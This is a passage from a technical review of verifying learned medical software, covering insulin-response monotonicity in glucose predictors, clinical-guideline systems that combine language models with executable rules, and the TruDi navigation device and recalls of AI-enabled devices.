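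The paper reports how large the violations can be but not how often they happen. A network that broke the rule for one glucose sequence in 10,800 would get the same figure as one that broke it for all of them. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a more informative check on a network for an avionics system. The check divides the inputs into regions and classifies each by whether monotonicity holds, partly fails or fails everywhere. With a similar classification, the designer of an insulin controller would know when to ignore the network.

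Kushner and colleagues looked at three glucose ranges separately. The violations were smallest when glucose was high and much larger when it was normal or low, where a mistaken dose does the most harm. The researchers suggest that the training data are responsible, since about 48% of the readings were high and only 6% were low. People with high glucose also often take a correction dose without eating, and the network can learn insulin's actual effect from these episodes.

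The researchers removed every sequence with a meal between the inputs and the predicted reading to keep meals from distorting what the networks learned. The networks learned the wrong relationship anyway. Unlogged meals may be one reason.

### Building the rule into the weights

M3 is built so that raising an insulin input never raises the predicted glucose. Each insulin input affects the prediction along paths through the network. If the product of the weights along each path is zero or negative, raising the input cannot raise the prediction, because ReLU never decreases as its input rises.

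In M3, the weights leaving the insulin inputs must be zero or negative, and all the later weights must be zero or positive. Whenever a training step gives a weight the wrong sign, the software resets it to zero. The glucose inputs have their own neurons in the first layer, so their weights there can have any sign. The solver confirmed that M3 always satisfied the rule.

In the toy network, the path with a weight of 0.5 breaks the sign condition, so the software would set that weight to zero and leave −2·ReLU(u − 1). The resulting prediction never rises as insulin increases, but it doesn't change at all over the first unit of insulin. The sign condition is also stricter than the rule, and would reject the version of the toy network that caused a false alarm even though that version is monotone.

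On the trial data, the constraints cost very little accuracy:

| Model | Typical error (root mean square) | Predictions within 20% of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| M1, basic | 46 mg/dL | 63% |
| M2, split first layer | 47 mg/dL | 62% |
| M3, split and constrained | 46 mg/dL | 61% |
| No change from the current reading | 56 mg/dL | 58% |

M3 is two percentage points worse than M1 on one measure and no worse on the other. These figures don't show that M1 and M2 had learned the effect of insulin backwards. In the data, 98% of the insulin values were small basal amounts, so a network can do well on average while learning very little about boluses.

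However, none of the networks predicts glucose well, including M3, which satisfies the rule. All of them are only about 10 mg/dL more accurate than assuming that glucose won't change, and an error of 46 mg/dL can be the difference between a normal reading and a dangerous one.

The rule is also weak, like the similar conditions Cai and colleagues used, because it doesn't set a minimum size for the predicted fall. M3 responded less to insulin than M1 and M2, and possibly less than a real person would. The two-copy method could check a stronger rule, for example that each extra unit of insulin lowers the prediction by at least 10 mg/dL. But somebody would have to justify that number for each patient, and the device would still need a limit on its doses, such as the one in GlucOS.

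Some devices avoid the problem by using simpler models. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) reports that the commercial system Tandem Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead with linear regression. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so an engineer can check the rule just by looking at the sign of each insulin coefficient.

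### An assurance case for an artificial pancreas

A proof about a glucose predictor is only one part of the argument that a device is safe. Bagheri and colleagues tried to set out more of that argument as an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators sometimes ask for assurance cases.

Their top claim is that the learned control software in an artificial pancreas is safe and effective. They divide this software into a neural network that predicts glucose and a control algorithm that chooses the dose, and make a separate claim about each:

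- The predictor is sufficiently safe and effective.
- The control algorithm is sufficiently safe and effective, assuming that the glucose predictions are accurate.

This division lets engineers examine the control algorithm without analysing a neural network. They can also replace the predictor and keep the argument about the control algorithm, provided the new predictor is accurate enough. The assumption that predictions are accurate connects the two claims, so the whole case depends on it.

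Bagheri and colleagues focused on the predictor and assumed that the control algorithm's requirements had already been examined. They left open whether the predictor works safely as part of the device.

The predictor was trained on simulated patients and uses an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data to predict glucose over the next half-hour. The simulator has 30 virtual patients, but ten were dropped, including half of the children, because their simulated glucose fell below zero. In testing, the typical error was 3.03 mg/dL, well within the target of 12 mg/dL.

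They also wrote eight requirements based on physiology, such as a limit on how fast glucose can change, a rise after meals and a fall after insulin. One concerned exercise, for which they had no data. They checked the other seven over the full range of inputs in the data, and the network violated all of them. They conclude that high accuracy doesn't show that a network has learned the physiology.

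The specification may have caused some of these failures. Two of the requirements were that insulin acts after a delay and that its level in the blood peaks after a certain time. Both were written as the same formula, which says that after a large enough dose, the last predicted glucose value must be between 70 and 180 mg/dL and all the earlier ones must be outside that range. A correct prediction for someone whose glucose stayed at 120 mg/dL throughout would violate this. The formula also can't express the requirement about peak insulin, because the network doesn't predict insulin levels.

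The researchers then narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties held. This is what they could prove about the original network, and what they couldn't:

| Glucose inputs (mg/dL) | Event | Property of the prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 to 180 | Any insulin and meals in the allowed range | Changes by at most 20 mg/dL in five minutes | Proved |
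| 211 to 220 | Insulin input of 5 at the last time step | At most 230 after 30 minutes | Proved |
| Exactly 180 | Meal input of 20 at the last time step | Above 200 after 30 minutes | Proved |
| 180 to 183 | Meal input of 20 at the last time step | Above 200 after 30 minutes | Violated |

The second property was meant to express that insulin lowers glucose, but it holds even if glucose is 215 and the network predicts 229 after a large dose. It doesn't compare the prediction with what the network would have predicted without the dose. The earlier study used two copies of the network to make that comparison. The last two rows show that these results are fragile. The network correctly predicts that a meal takes glucose from 180 to above 200, but the property fails if the readings can be as high as 183.

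Bagheri and colleagues also trained a larger network, with 128 and 64 neurons in its first two layers instead of eight in each. It satisfied some properties that the small network violated, but failed one that the small network satisfied. Proving the limit on glucose changes for inputs from 109 to 180 took 16 days.

None of this comes close to establishing the assumption that joins the two claims. The claim about the control algorithm includes no numerical threshold for "accurate". If the algorithm were safe only when every prediction was within, say, 20 mg/dL, knowing the average error wouldn't be enough, as with the glucose sensor in GlucOS. Even with a typical error of 3.03 mg/dL, one prediction in a hundred could be wrong by 30 mg/dL. Only 0.11% of the simulated data had low glucose, so a predictor could fail badly there with little effect on its average error.

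The paper describes its results as preliminary, and its assurance case shows where evidence is missing. The case could be stronger if the assumption were a measurable limit on prediction errors, which the device could check during use by comparing each forecast with the reading that follows.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

Verification tools have improved considerably since these studies, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. In the most recent one, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the competition had 30 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from 25 in the previous edition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

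The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. M1 has only 201 parameters, so size should not be an obstacle for glucose predictors like those in the 2020 study. But size is not a very good guide to difficulty. Some problems for the largest network, an image classifier, are easier because they allow only one pixel to change. In another set of problems, a tool rewrites a network so that more of its neurons could be either on or off, which makes its properties harder to prove even though its outputs are exactly the same.

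Some verification problems remain hard even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, on six such image classifiers. It had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or about 5%. On the worst network, it ran out of time on 14% of the problems.

Until the version released in 2026, the competition's standard file format could not express a property involving two copies of the same network. The organisers also included a set of monotonicity problems for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. An engineer could now write the insulin rule in the same format and give it to several tools.

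Verification tools can contain bugs. The competition organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run that input through the network to check. A report that a property holds is harder to check, so some problem sets include violations that are known in advance but difficult to find. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds when a search of sample inputs finds no violation, and its developer acknowledges that these results are unsound.

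A language model wrote most of vibecheck, the second-placed tool. Its two developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. A separate proof checker verified the machine-written proofs for open-source libraries, but users of a verifier like vibecheck have to trust the program itself, which becomes part of the trusted computing base.

This literature still has few medical applications. Newcomb and Ochoa sorted their 46 studies by application, and none of the groups is medical, although several are named after a type of network and could include medical uses. Most of the networks were small or medium-sized, and only seven studies explicitly discussed their own limitations. In the 2026 competition, the network closest to medicine is a small classifier meant to help stop chatbots from giving harmful medical advice.

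Verification now covers more types of network. In 2022, Bagheri and colleagues knew of no tool that could check a broad range of properties for recurrent networks, which process a series of readings one at a time and are common in glucose prediction. Newcomb and Ochoa list four studies that verify such networks. One method copies the recurrent layer for each time step, which removes the recurrence but makes the network much larger.

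### Robustness and the missing definition of a tumour

Many of the competition's problems concern local robustness. For an image classifier, this means that small changes to a particular image don't change the answer. If x is the original image and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, the property is:

every pixel of x′ is within ε of x  ⇒  the network puts x′ in the same class as x

Robustness is popular partly because it can be specified without defining the right answer. It only requires the network to give consistent outputs for similar inputs. If the network classifies a malignant mole as harmless, a robustness proof shows that it will make the same mistake for every slightly altered version of the photograph.

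Researchers often count only the images that a network classifies correctly and for which they can also prove robustness. For one of the six classifiers in the α,β-CROWN test, 84% of the images were classified correctly, but only 66% were both correct and proved robust to changes in brightness of at most 2 steps out of 255. The proof covers only the tested images and small changes to them, so it doesn't apply to the next patient's scan.

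A proof of correctness would have to cover every scan, and would need a specification such as "if the image shows a tumour, the network reports a tumour". To check this, a tool needs a formula that takes pixel values and returns true exactly when there is a tumour. Nobody has such a formula and, as with insulin doses, anybody who did could use it in place of the network. Radiologists can label example scans, but the labelled scans only provide test data and don't define what counts as a tumour in other scans.

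Medical classifiers have also failed in ways that robustness proofs would be unlikely to catch. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) mentions a system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient characteristics and hospital processes, almost regardless of the X-ray. Such a system could be very robust to pixel changes because it hardly uses the pixels. In another case, surgical ink marks on the skin influenced a melanoma-recognition system. An ink mark changes some pixels far more than a robustness proof allows.

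One way around the missing definition is to use a second network that generates images. In one of the competition's problem sets, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a given distance, and another network estimates that distance from the picture. Because the generator was given the correct distance, a tool can check that the estimate is always close enough. Researchers could in principle do the same for tumour size, using generated scans. The proof would cover only generated tumours, so someone would still have to show that real ones look like them.

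Formal properties are easier to specify for glucose predictors than for networks that read medical images, because each input to a glucose predictor is a quantity with a known meaning. More insulin is represented by a larger value in a specific input, whereas a larger tumour doesn't correspond to any fixed change in particular pixels.

### Arithmetic and retraining

Most verification methods treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round. When Ladner and colleagues checked violations, an input very close to the limit could break a property in one program and satisfy it in another. They therefore used one fixed version of the software to run the networks, which they acknowledge makes the results repeatable but doesn't remove the problem. Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT's developers say that its results on ordinary processors remain sound with rounded arithmetic.

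Small medical devices may round a network's weights much more coarsely to save memory and power, a technique called quantisation. Suppose a predictor's response to insulin is the sum of three weights, −1.04, 0.56 and 0.46. The total is −0.02, so more insulin slightly lowers the prediction. Rounded to one decimal place, the weights become −1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, and the total is +0.1, so more insulin raises the prediction and the network on the device breaks a rule that the original satisfied.

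Newcomb and Ochoa describe several ways to verify quantised networks. Some tools analyse the rounded network directly, and one method proves a limit on how far the rounded network's output can differ from the original's. M3 has an advantage because its guarantee depends only on the signs of its weights, and rounding can turn a small negative weight into zero but not into a positive number.

Retraining is a bigger problem for most of these proofs, because each new set of weights needs its own proof. If a proof takes 16 days, a predictor retrained every week would always run on unverified weights. For a network like M3, the software only has to check the sign of each weight after retraining, which takes a fraction of a second.

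## Language models and executable clinical guidelines

A glucose predictor receives numbers from a sensor and a pump, but most medical decisions depend partly on facts found only in written notes, which ordinary software can't interpret. A language model can serve as a recommender because it can read the notes and propose a treatment. The procedure it should follow is often already published as a clinical guideline, a set of recommendations for managing a condition. Engineers can write the guideline as code and keep it separate from the language model, much as Brown and colleagues kept their task model separate from the dose calculation.

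### Executable guidelines before language models

*What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* identifies ONCOCIN and HELP, in the early 1980s, as the first attempts to put guidelines into software. A later language, Arden Syntax, stores each medical decision as a separate module. *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval* lists the four slots at the core of a module as data, evoke, logic and action. In a module that warns about failing kidneys, the data slot would fetch the latest blood result and the evoke slot would run the module whenever a new result arrived. The logic slot would compare the result with a threshold, and the action slot would alert the doctor. Arden Syntax became an industry standard, and *A national clinical decision support infrastructure* reports that several commercial record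 systems supported it.

PROforma describes a whole process over time rather than a single decision. An enquiry is a request for data, a decision is a choice between candidates, an action is a request for someone to do something, and a plan is a group of other tasks. Tasks can have preconditions, which work like guards in Event-B. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (Sutton, Taylor and Earle, 2006) describes a PROforma system for a small study of people with high blood pressure. Pharmacists at six pharmacies took the measurements. The software advised whether the patient should come back in two, four or eight weeks, see a doctor urgently or change medication, but only someone with authority to prescribe could change the medication.

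In both languages, the rules run on structured data that a person or a database supplies. Language models could extract those data from notes and do much of the slow work of writing the rules.

### From a decision tree to a function

Metformin is a common tablet for type 2 diabetes. The kidneys remove it from the body, so doctors reduce or stop it when the kidneys fail. They judge this by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, which is around 100 in a healthy young adult. A simplified guideline might be this decision tree:

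1. Is the eGFR below 30? If so, stop metformin.
2. If not, is it below 45? If so, reduce the dose.
3. Otherwise, continue.

As a function of the eGFR, e, it is:

f(e) = stop if e < 30;  reduce if 30 ≤ e < 45;  continue if e ≥ 45

A real recommendation has more inputs, such as age, other drugs and illnesses. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, write the general form as Y = f(X), where X is the list of patient variables and Y is the recommended action. Each branch of the tree tests a condition such as "age ≥ 65" or "eGFR < 30", and the path taken explains the result.

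Functions like this are easy to verify. A solver can prove that every possible eGFR leads to exactly one action, and that a lower eGFR never leads to a higher dose. If a programmer wrote the second condition as "30 < e < 45", the first proof would fail because no branch would cover an eGFR of exactly 30. Brown's model has the same kind of gap for a dose of exactly zero.

### Three places for the language model

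Three research systems from 2026 combine guidelines and language models in different ways. Shen and colleagues built MedGuideX. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MedDEx, and *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin. The researchers tested all three systems on benchmarks, not in patient care.

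| | MedDEx (Lu and colleagues) | VerClin (Fan and colleagues) | MedGuideX (Shen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job of the guideline code | Selects the treatment pathway | Selects guidance to put in the prompt | Produces training questions and answers |
| What decides the treatment | The rules, unless they leave several options open | The language model | The language model |
| What the researchers checked | The rule code, by tests and their own review | The form of the rules and the evidence for each match | The guideline functions, by automated tests and another language model |
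| What they proved about the treatment | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### MedDEx: the model reads and the rules decide

In MedDEx, a language model extracts facts from the patient's record. Ordinary code then works out anything that follows from those facts, such as the stage of a cancer, and selects a treatment pathway. The language model writes the final plan using only the guidance for that pathway.

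The most useful experiment compares the rules with a language model on identical inputs. Lu and colleagues used a benchmark of 1,000 lung cancer records, with nine possible treatment scenarios such as "postoperative" or "advanced, first treatment". They gave the rules and the language model the same patient facts and the correct stage, and compared each choice with the scenario implied by the treating doctor's plan:

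| What chose the scenario | Agreement with the doctor's plan |
|---|---|
| Language model with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% |
| With the guideline's entry rules added to the prompt | 59.5% |
| With step-by-step reasoning as well | 58.3% |
| With nine worked examples as well | 35.4% |
| Rules run as code | 79.9% |

The language model often chose the wrong scenario even with the relevant rules in its input. More reasoning did not improve its choices, and the worked examples made them much worse.

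Lu and colleagues tested only small language models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at choosing scenarios. They used two far stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only to draft the rule code. A strong model might close much of the gap. The 79.9% figure isn't the accuracy of the rules, because a keyword program derived the reference scenarios from the doctors' plans, and a doctor may have had good reason to depart from the guideline.

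On a second benchmark, with 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines, MedDEx reached the right conclusion 96.3% of the time with one of the models, compared with 83.7% for the best alternative. On a third, a multiple-choice test, its advantage was less than half a percentage point, partly because the rules often left several answers open.

### VerClin: the rules select what the model reads

Fan and colleagues focused on dangers that a language model might overlook because they are unlikely. In their hypothetical example, a 52-year-old man has chest tightness on exertion and a normal first blood test for heart damage. He also has a sore calf and recently took a 13-hour flight, which together suggest a possible blood clot in the lung. A model that looks for the most likely explanation might recommend sending him home.

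VerClin uses a language model to turn each guideline into conditions that trigger it and conditions that exclude it. Another step turns the conversation with the patient into separate claims, each linked to the words that support it. A fixed logical procedure then compares the claims with the conditions and labels each condition as supported, contradicted, both or unknown. A guideline matches only if the evidence supports a complete trigger, and a supported exclusion always overrides the match.

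The system then sorts the matching guidelines by adding two ranks:

position = 1 + priority rank (0 for critical to 3 for low) + trigger rank (0 for strong to 2 for weak)

Critical-priority guidance on blood clots with a weak trigger scores 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, while low-priority advice with a strong trigger scores 1 + 3 + 0 = 4. The model reads the guidance on clots first because it has the lower score.

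After the matching, language models acting as specialists discard guidance that doesn't suit the case, and GPT-5.2 writes the answer. It is instructed to include the accepted guidance, but Fan and colleagues state that they have no output checker and claim no verified safety guarantee. The logic can show why a guideline entered the prompt, but a doctor would still have to read the answer to see whether the model followed it.

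VerClin scored 50.4% on 1,000 difficult health conversations, compared with 45.7% for GPT-5.2 with a search tool that supplied the five most relevant guidelines as plain text. On 525 questions from clinicians, VerClin scored 74.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 69.9%. Both systems scored 90.5% on a third set of 211 cases.

These scores probably overstate the system's performance. Fan and colleagues drew the guidelines from the benchmarks' own scoring material and corrected their rules using failures on the benchmarks for which they report results. They say they excluded the test data, but they also report how often the specialists rejected guidance written for the case being tested, which suggests that some of the data remained. The search tool used the same guidelines, so the comparison between those two systems is more reliable than the scores themselves.

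### MedGuideX: the model learns from the rules

Shen and colleagues used executable guidelines only to train a language model. They began with 37,970 documents, kept 841, and had language models turn the recommendations into 2,793 Python functions. Running a function on an invented patient gives the guideline's answer, so the researchers could produce thousands of training questions without having doctors label them.

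Half the questions ask what to do for a given patient, and the other half ask what to do if one fact about the patient were different. With the metformin tree, a question of the second kind might change the eGFR from 50 to 25. The actual questions of this kind also hide one of the patient's other variables, which the model has to infer from the original outcome. The researchers first trained the model on worked answers to both kinds of question, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that matched the function's output.

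Training with executable guidelines raised average accuracy on four medical benchmarks from 53.3% to 58.8%. Training on the guidelines' raw text lowered it to 48.5%, so the executable form seems to matter. But the benchmarks consist of exam questions and diagnoses, and don't directly test whether the model follows guidelines. A model could diagnose more patients correctly and still continue metformin at an eGFR of 28, which guidelines advise against.

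On the exam questions, MedGuideX corrected 110 of the original model's wrong answers but got 22 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly. The guideline functions don't run when someone uses the model, so they can't catch such errors. Developers could use the functions to check the trained model's answers, as a shield does, but Shen and colleagues didn't test this. When a guideline changes, developers would have to retrain the model, whereas in MedDEx they could edit the rule.

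### A misread kidney result

Suppose a patient on metformin has two kidney results in their notes, an eGFR of 58 from January and one of 28 from this morning, after a week of vomiting. A language model extracts the 58, so the verified function returns "continue", although the right action is "stop".

Every theorem about the function remains true, including this one:

e < 30 ⇒ f(e) = stop

The theorem is about the number that the function f receives. If g is the extraction step, the software computes f(g(notes)), and the theorem applies to the patient only if g(notes) is their current eGFR. Proving that would require a formal definition of what any set of notes means, including abbreviations, typing errors and results copied from old letters. Nobody has such a definition, or a similar formula for which pixels show a tumour.

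Lu and colleagues report a similar mistake on a real record. A surgeon had removed a patient's lung tumour and found cancer in one of two nearby lymph nodes. LCAgent, an earlier system that also selects the scenario by rules, recorded the nodes as free of cancer and got the stage wrong. MedDEx read this case correctly, but it found the exact stage in only 18% to 32% of records across three language models and two languages.

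The rules' performance depends heavily on the quality of the extraction. MedDEx's rules agreed with the doctor's plan in 67.0% of cases when MedDEx had to determine the stage itself, but in only 24.7% when the same rules had to rely on a free-text summary and a stage predicted by the language model.

Many errors are harmless, though, because they don't cross a threshold. Reading 58 as 85 would leave the metformin decision unchanged. In the lung cancer test, removing the code that calculates the stage cut the share of stages that were exactly right by 18.8 percentage points, but reduced agreement on the final plan by only 1.3 points.

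### Checks on the extraction

A range check rejects impossible values. It would catch an eGFR of 280, where the model had added a digit to 28, but it would accept 58, which is an ordinary result. The software could also require the model to quote the words it relied on, then check that they appear in the notes. This catches invented numbers but not the use of the January result, which does appear in the notes.

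In a better design, the model extracts every eGFR and its date from the notes, and ordinary code selects the latest. MedDEx divides the work this way when it calculates a cancer stage. The model could still miss the latest result, so software that can read the laboratory's database directly should do that instead.

A clinician can confirm the value before the function uses it. The screen should show "eGFR 58, January" and not just "continue metformin", because the old date would make the clinician suspicious. This protection is weaker if a hurried clinician has 20 values to confirm.

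Software should make no recommendation when a necessary value is missing, but this is easy to get wrong. For example, if a program stores a missing eGFR as "not a number", both comparisons in the metformin tree are false, so the program reaches the last branch and returns "continue".

The rules in MedDEx may have a similar weakness. They first check for metastatic cancer with a known driver mutation, which some drugs target, and assign most other untreated metastatic cases to the "no driver mutation" scenario. As printed, they would treat a patient whose mutation test result is pending like one who tested negative. The extraction step can record "unknown", and the model that writes the plan has access to that value, but Lu and colleagues didn't test a version that refuses to answer.

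VerClin has an explicit "unknown" value, but an exclusion with that value doesn't cancel a match. If a rule recommends metformin unless the eGFR is below 30, and the notes don't mention the kidneys, the recommendation still goes through to the next step. Because metformin is dangerous in kidney failure, a missing eGFR should block the recommendation by default. An engineer could add a guard that requires a recent eGFR and prove that no recommendation gets past it without one, but the software would still depend on the language model for the date of the test.

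Another option is to estimate the probability that the model's conclusion is right and send doubtful cases to a person. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, had a language model rate each step of a diagnosis against relevant guidelines. They combined the ratings and used cases with known answers to convert the total into a probability. Across three diseases, the method separated correct diagnoses from wrong ones well (an AUROC above 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, the ratings are still a language model's judgements. If the rating model is given only a summary with the eGFR of 58, continuing metformin will look reasonable.

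### Wrong rules and conflicting guidelines

The rules themselves may be wrong if a language model wrote them. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) used a language model to convert British guidelines for lung and pancreatic cancer into code. Expert reviewers found that the model had translated most recommendations correctly. On 20 invented pancreatic cancer patients, the code's recommendations scored 82.5% on F1, which penalises both wrong and missing recommendations.

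Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, checked 565 machine-written rules by hand and found 80.1% exactly right. The most common error was losing context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" might become a rule that omits the condition that the patient has diabetes, and so applies to everyone. Proving that the software follows this rule would make the mistake look trustworthy without correcting it.

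Correctly translated guidelines can also disagree. Xie and Du give the example of two guidelines from 2023 that contradict each other on whether patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45 should take empagliflozin, a drug for diabetes that also protects the kidneys. They used a solver to look for such conflicts in 12 Chinese guidelines on this family of drugs. If one rule recommends a drug under condition C₁ and another forbids it under condition C₂, the solver looks for a patient who satisfies:

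C₁ ∧ C₂

If there is one, the rules conflict. If the solver proves that there isn't, they never do, at least as the researchers encoded them.

After correcting the rules by hand, Xie and Du found only 37 pairs of rules that gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients, but 2,442 pairs that conflicted only where two groups of patients overlap. For example, one rule recommends a drug for chronic kidney disease and another advises against it for low blood pressure, so they conflict only for a patient with both. Specialists who write a guideline for a single disease could easily miss such conflicts.

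Language models were poor at spotting these conflicts. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.30, compared with 0.86 for the full system, even with its translation errors. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because the researchers built the test from the system's output and then had experts correct it. Still, solvers are good at searching for a patient who meets two sets of conditions.

When recommendations conflict, the solver can't determine whether a patient's kidneys or blood pressure should take priority. Clinicians could set priorities in advance, and an engineer could then prove that these cover every conflict. Where no priority is set, the software should show both recommendations rather than silently apply whichever rule comes first in the code.

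### Patients who don't fit the guideline

The metformin function returns an action for any number, including the eGFR of a child, a pregnant woman or someone on dialysis, for whom the guideline may not have been written. A safer function would first test whether the guideline applies, and would be able to return "refer to a doctor". The blood pressure system of Sutton and colleagues could advise that an extreme case leave the study and return to conventional care.

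Sutton and colleagues also deliberately left some decisions to doctors, such as which drug to add when a patient needed a second one for blood pressure. The software could have recommended a drug, but the researchers thought doctors would trust the system more if they made the detailed decisions themselves.

Even when a guideline applies, a doctor can have good reasons to depart from it. If a patient's eGFR has varied between 44 and 46 for years, changing the dose every time it crosses 45 would make little sense. Software should therefore let the doctor override the recommendation and record why. The recorded reasons might show that a rule is too strict, or that the extraction step keeps making the same mistake. Engineers can prove that no prescription changes without the doctor's confirmation, whatever the language model recommends.

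### Fixed rules or flexible models

The best argument for encoding a guideline as fixed rules is that its writers have already made the decisions. If they have agreed to stop metformin below an eGFR of 30, a language model that works this out again for each patient can only match the rule or get it wrong. The code gives the same answer for the same input, and when the answer is wrong, an engineer can find out whether the error was in the extracted eGFR or in the rule.

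The best argument for flexible models is that the rules may leave out an important fact. Suppose a patient has been vomiting for a week and this morning's blood test hasn't come back. The latest available eGFR is 58, so the function correctly returns "continue". But vomiting can damage the kidneys through dehydration, and the decision tree has no branch for it. A language model that reads the whole record could notice the vomiting and suggest waiting for the test result.

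Two of the studies offer some support for this argument. VerClin's score on the clinicians' questions fell by 8.7 percentage points when Fan and colleagues stopped a language model from judging conditions that the strict logic couldn't settle. When Shen and colleagues made a model write and follow a decision tree for each case, average accuracy fell from 53.3% to 40.2%. That experiment tested hastily written trees for diagnosis more than a good guideline, but it suggests that forcing every medical question into a tree is a bad idea.

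For metformin, a language model and an executable guideline can work together if the model can only make the guideline's recommendation more cautious. It could request a blood test or suggest pausing the drug, but it couldn't change "stop" to "continue", and an engineer could prove that this restriction holds. This wouldn't suit every drug, because stopping a blood thinner, for example, can be as dangerous as continuing it. For such drugs, neither action is a safe default, and a doctor has to decide.

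## TruDi, recalls and the rules for learned medical devices

During surgery through the nose, the camera view may not show how close an instrument is to an artery behind the bone. Navigation systems show the surgeon the instrument's position on a scan of the patient's head. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software in its navigation system, TruDi, would use machine learning. Reuters published an investigation of TruDi in February 2026.

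TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of the skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

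### What the reports can show

All these reports are unconfirmed and can be incomplete. The FDA does not use them to establish what caused an accident. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Acclarent denies their allegations, which Reuters could not verify. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device.

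Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in roughly four years is about 25 a year, so reports came in around nine times as fast after the change. But if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation stayed the same, so comparing the two periods requires the number of operations in each. Publicity about AI may also have made hospitals more likely to file reports.

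It isn't clear that the learned part was involved, either. Acclarent said on LinkedIn that the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. Most of the reports are about the position of the instrument, which a navigation system normally gets from a tracking sensor, not a trained model. The positions could have been wrong for reasons unrelated to learning, or the update could have disturbed older code. Only logs from the operations, or side-by-side tests of the two software versions, could settle this.

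### What to specify when the output is a position

If an insulin recommender proposes 45 units, other software can cut the dose to 10. TruDi's output is a position shown as a point on a screen, and software can't cap it the same way because a wrong position looks as reasonable as a right one. A wrong point causes harm only when a surgeon acts on it.

Engineers could specify a limit on the error instead:

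distance between displayed position and true position ≤ e

A manufacturer can test the accuracy of the displayed position on a model skull, where the true position is known. During an operation the true position is unknown, so the software has to rely on indirect signs of accuracy, mainly the quality of the registration, the step that lines up the scan with the patient's head. A surgeon might touch several points on the face with a tracked probe, and the software then calculates how well those points match the scan.

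Registration can be inaccurate deeper in the head even when it matches well on the face. If it is exact at the tip of the nose but rotated by 3 degrees, a point 80 mm deeper is displaced by 80 mm × tan 3°, or about 4.2 mm. A surgeon who checked the system by touching the tip of the nose would find no error.

The rules for warnings are easier to verify. A task model could include the rule that the screen always shows a warning with a position when the registration mismatch is above a limit or the tracking reference has moved since the last check. This is a condition on the software's own states, so engineers could prove it the way Masci and colleagues proved the confirmation rule for a pump.

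A warning about a nearby artery needs two error limits. Let e be the largest error in the instrument's position and m the furthest that any part of the real artery lies from the artery as the software has outlined it. Then:

true distance to artery ≥ displayed distance − e − m

With e = 2 mm and m = 1 mm, software that warns whenever the displayed distance is under 5 mm guarantees a warning before the instrument comes within 2 mm of the artery. This is easy to prove, but e and m are hard to justify, especially m if a trained model draws the outline, since nobody has a formula for which pixels show an artery. Manufacturers would have to measure m by comparing the model's outlines with ones drawn by experts. If the true value of e were 6 mm, the instrument could touch the artery without any warning. If the manufacturer chose very cautious values, the alarm would sound through much of an ordinary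 operation, and surgeons would soon learn to ignore it.

### Sixty devices and 182 recalls

For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 FDA-cleared AI-enabled devices from across the market against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. A recall in the United States often means a software correction or a new warning, and doesn't necessarily take the device out of use.

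The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, which gave 182 events, or about three per recalled device. They sorted the events by the manufacturer's stated cause. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109, and delays or loss of function for 44. Most of the rest were physical or biochemical hazards.

Of the 182 recall events, 43% came within a year of clearance, which the researchers put at about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. This figure measures how early the recalls came, not how often manufacturers recall AI devices. It is also somewhat inflated, because many of the devices were only a year or two old when the study ended, so any recalls they had were bound to be early.

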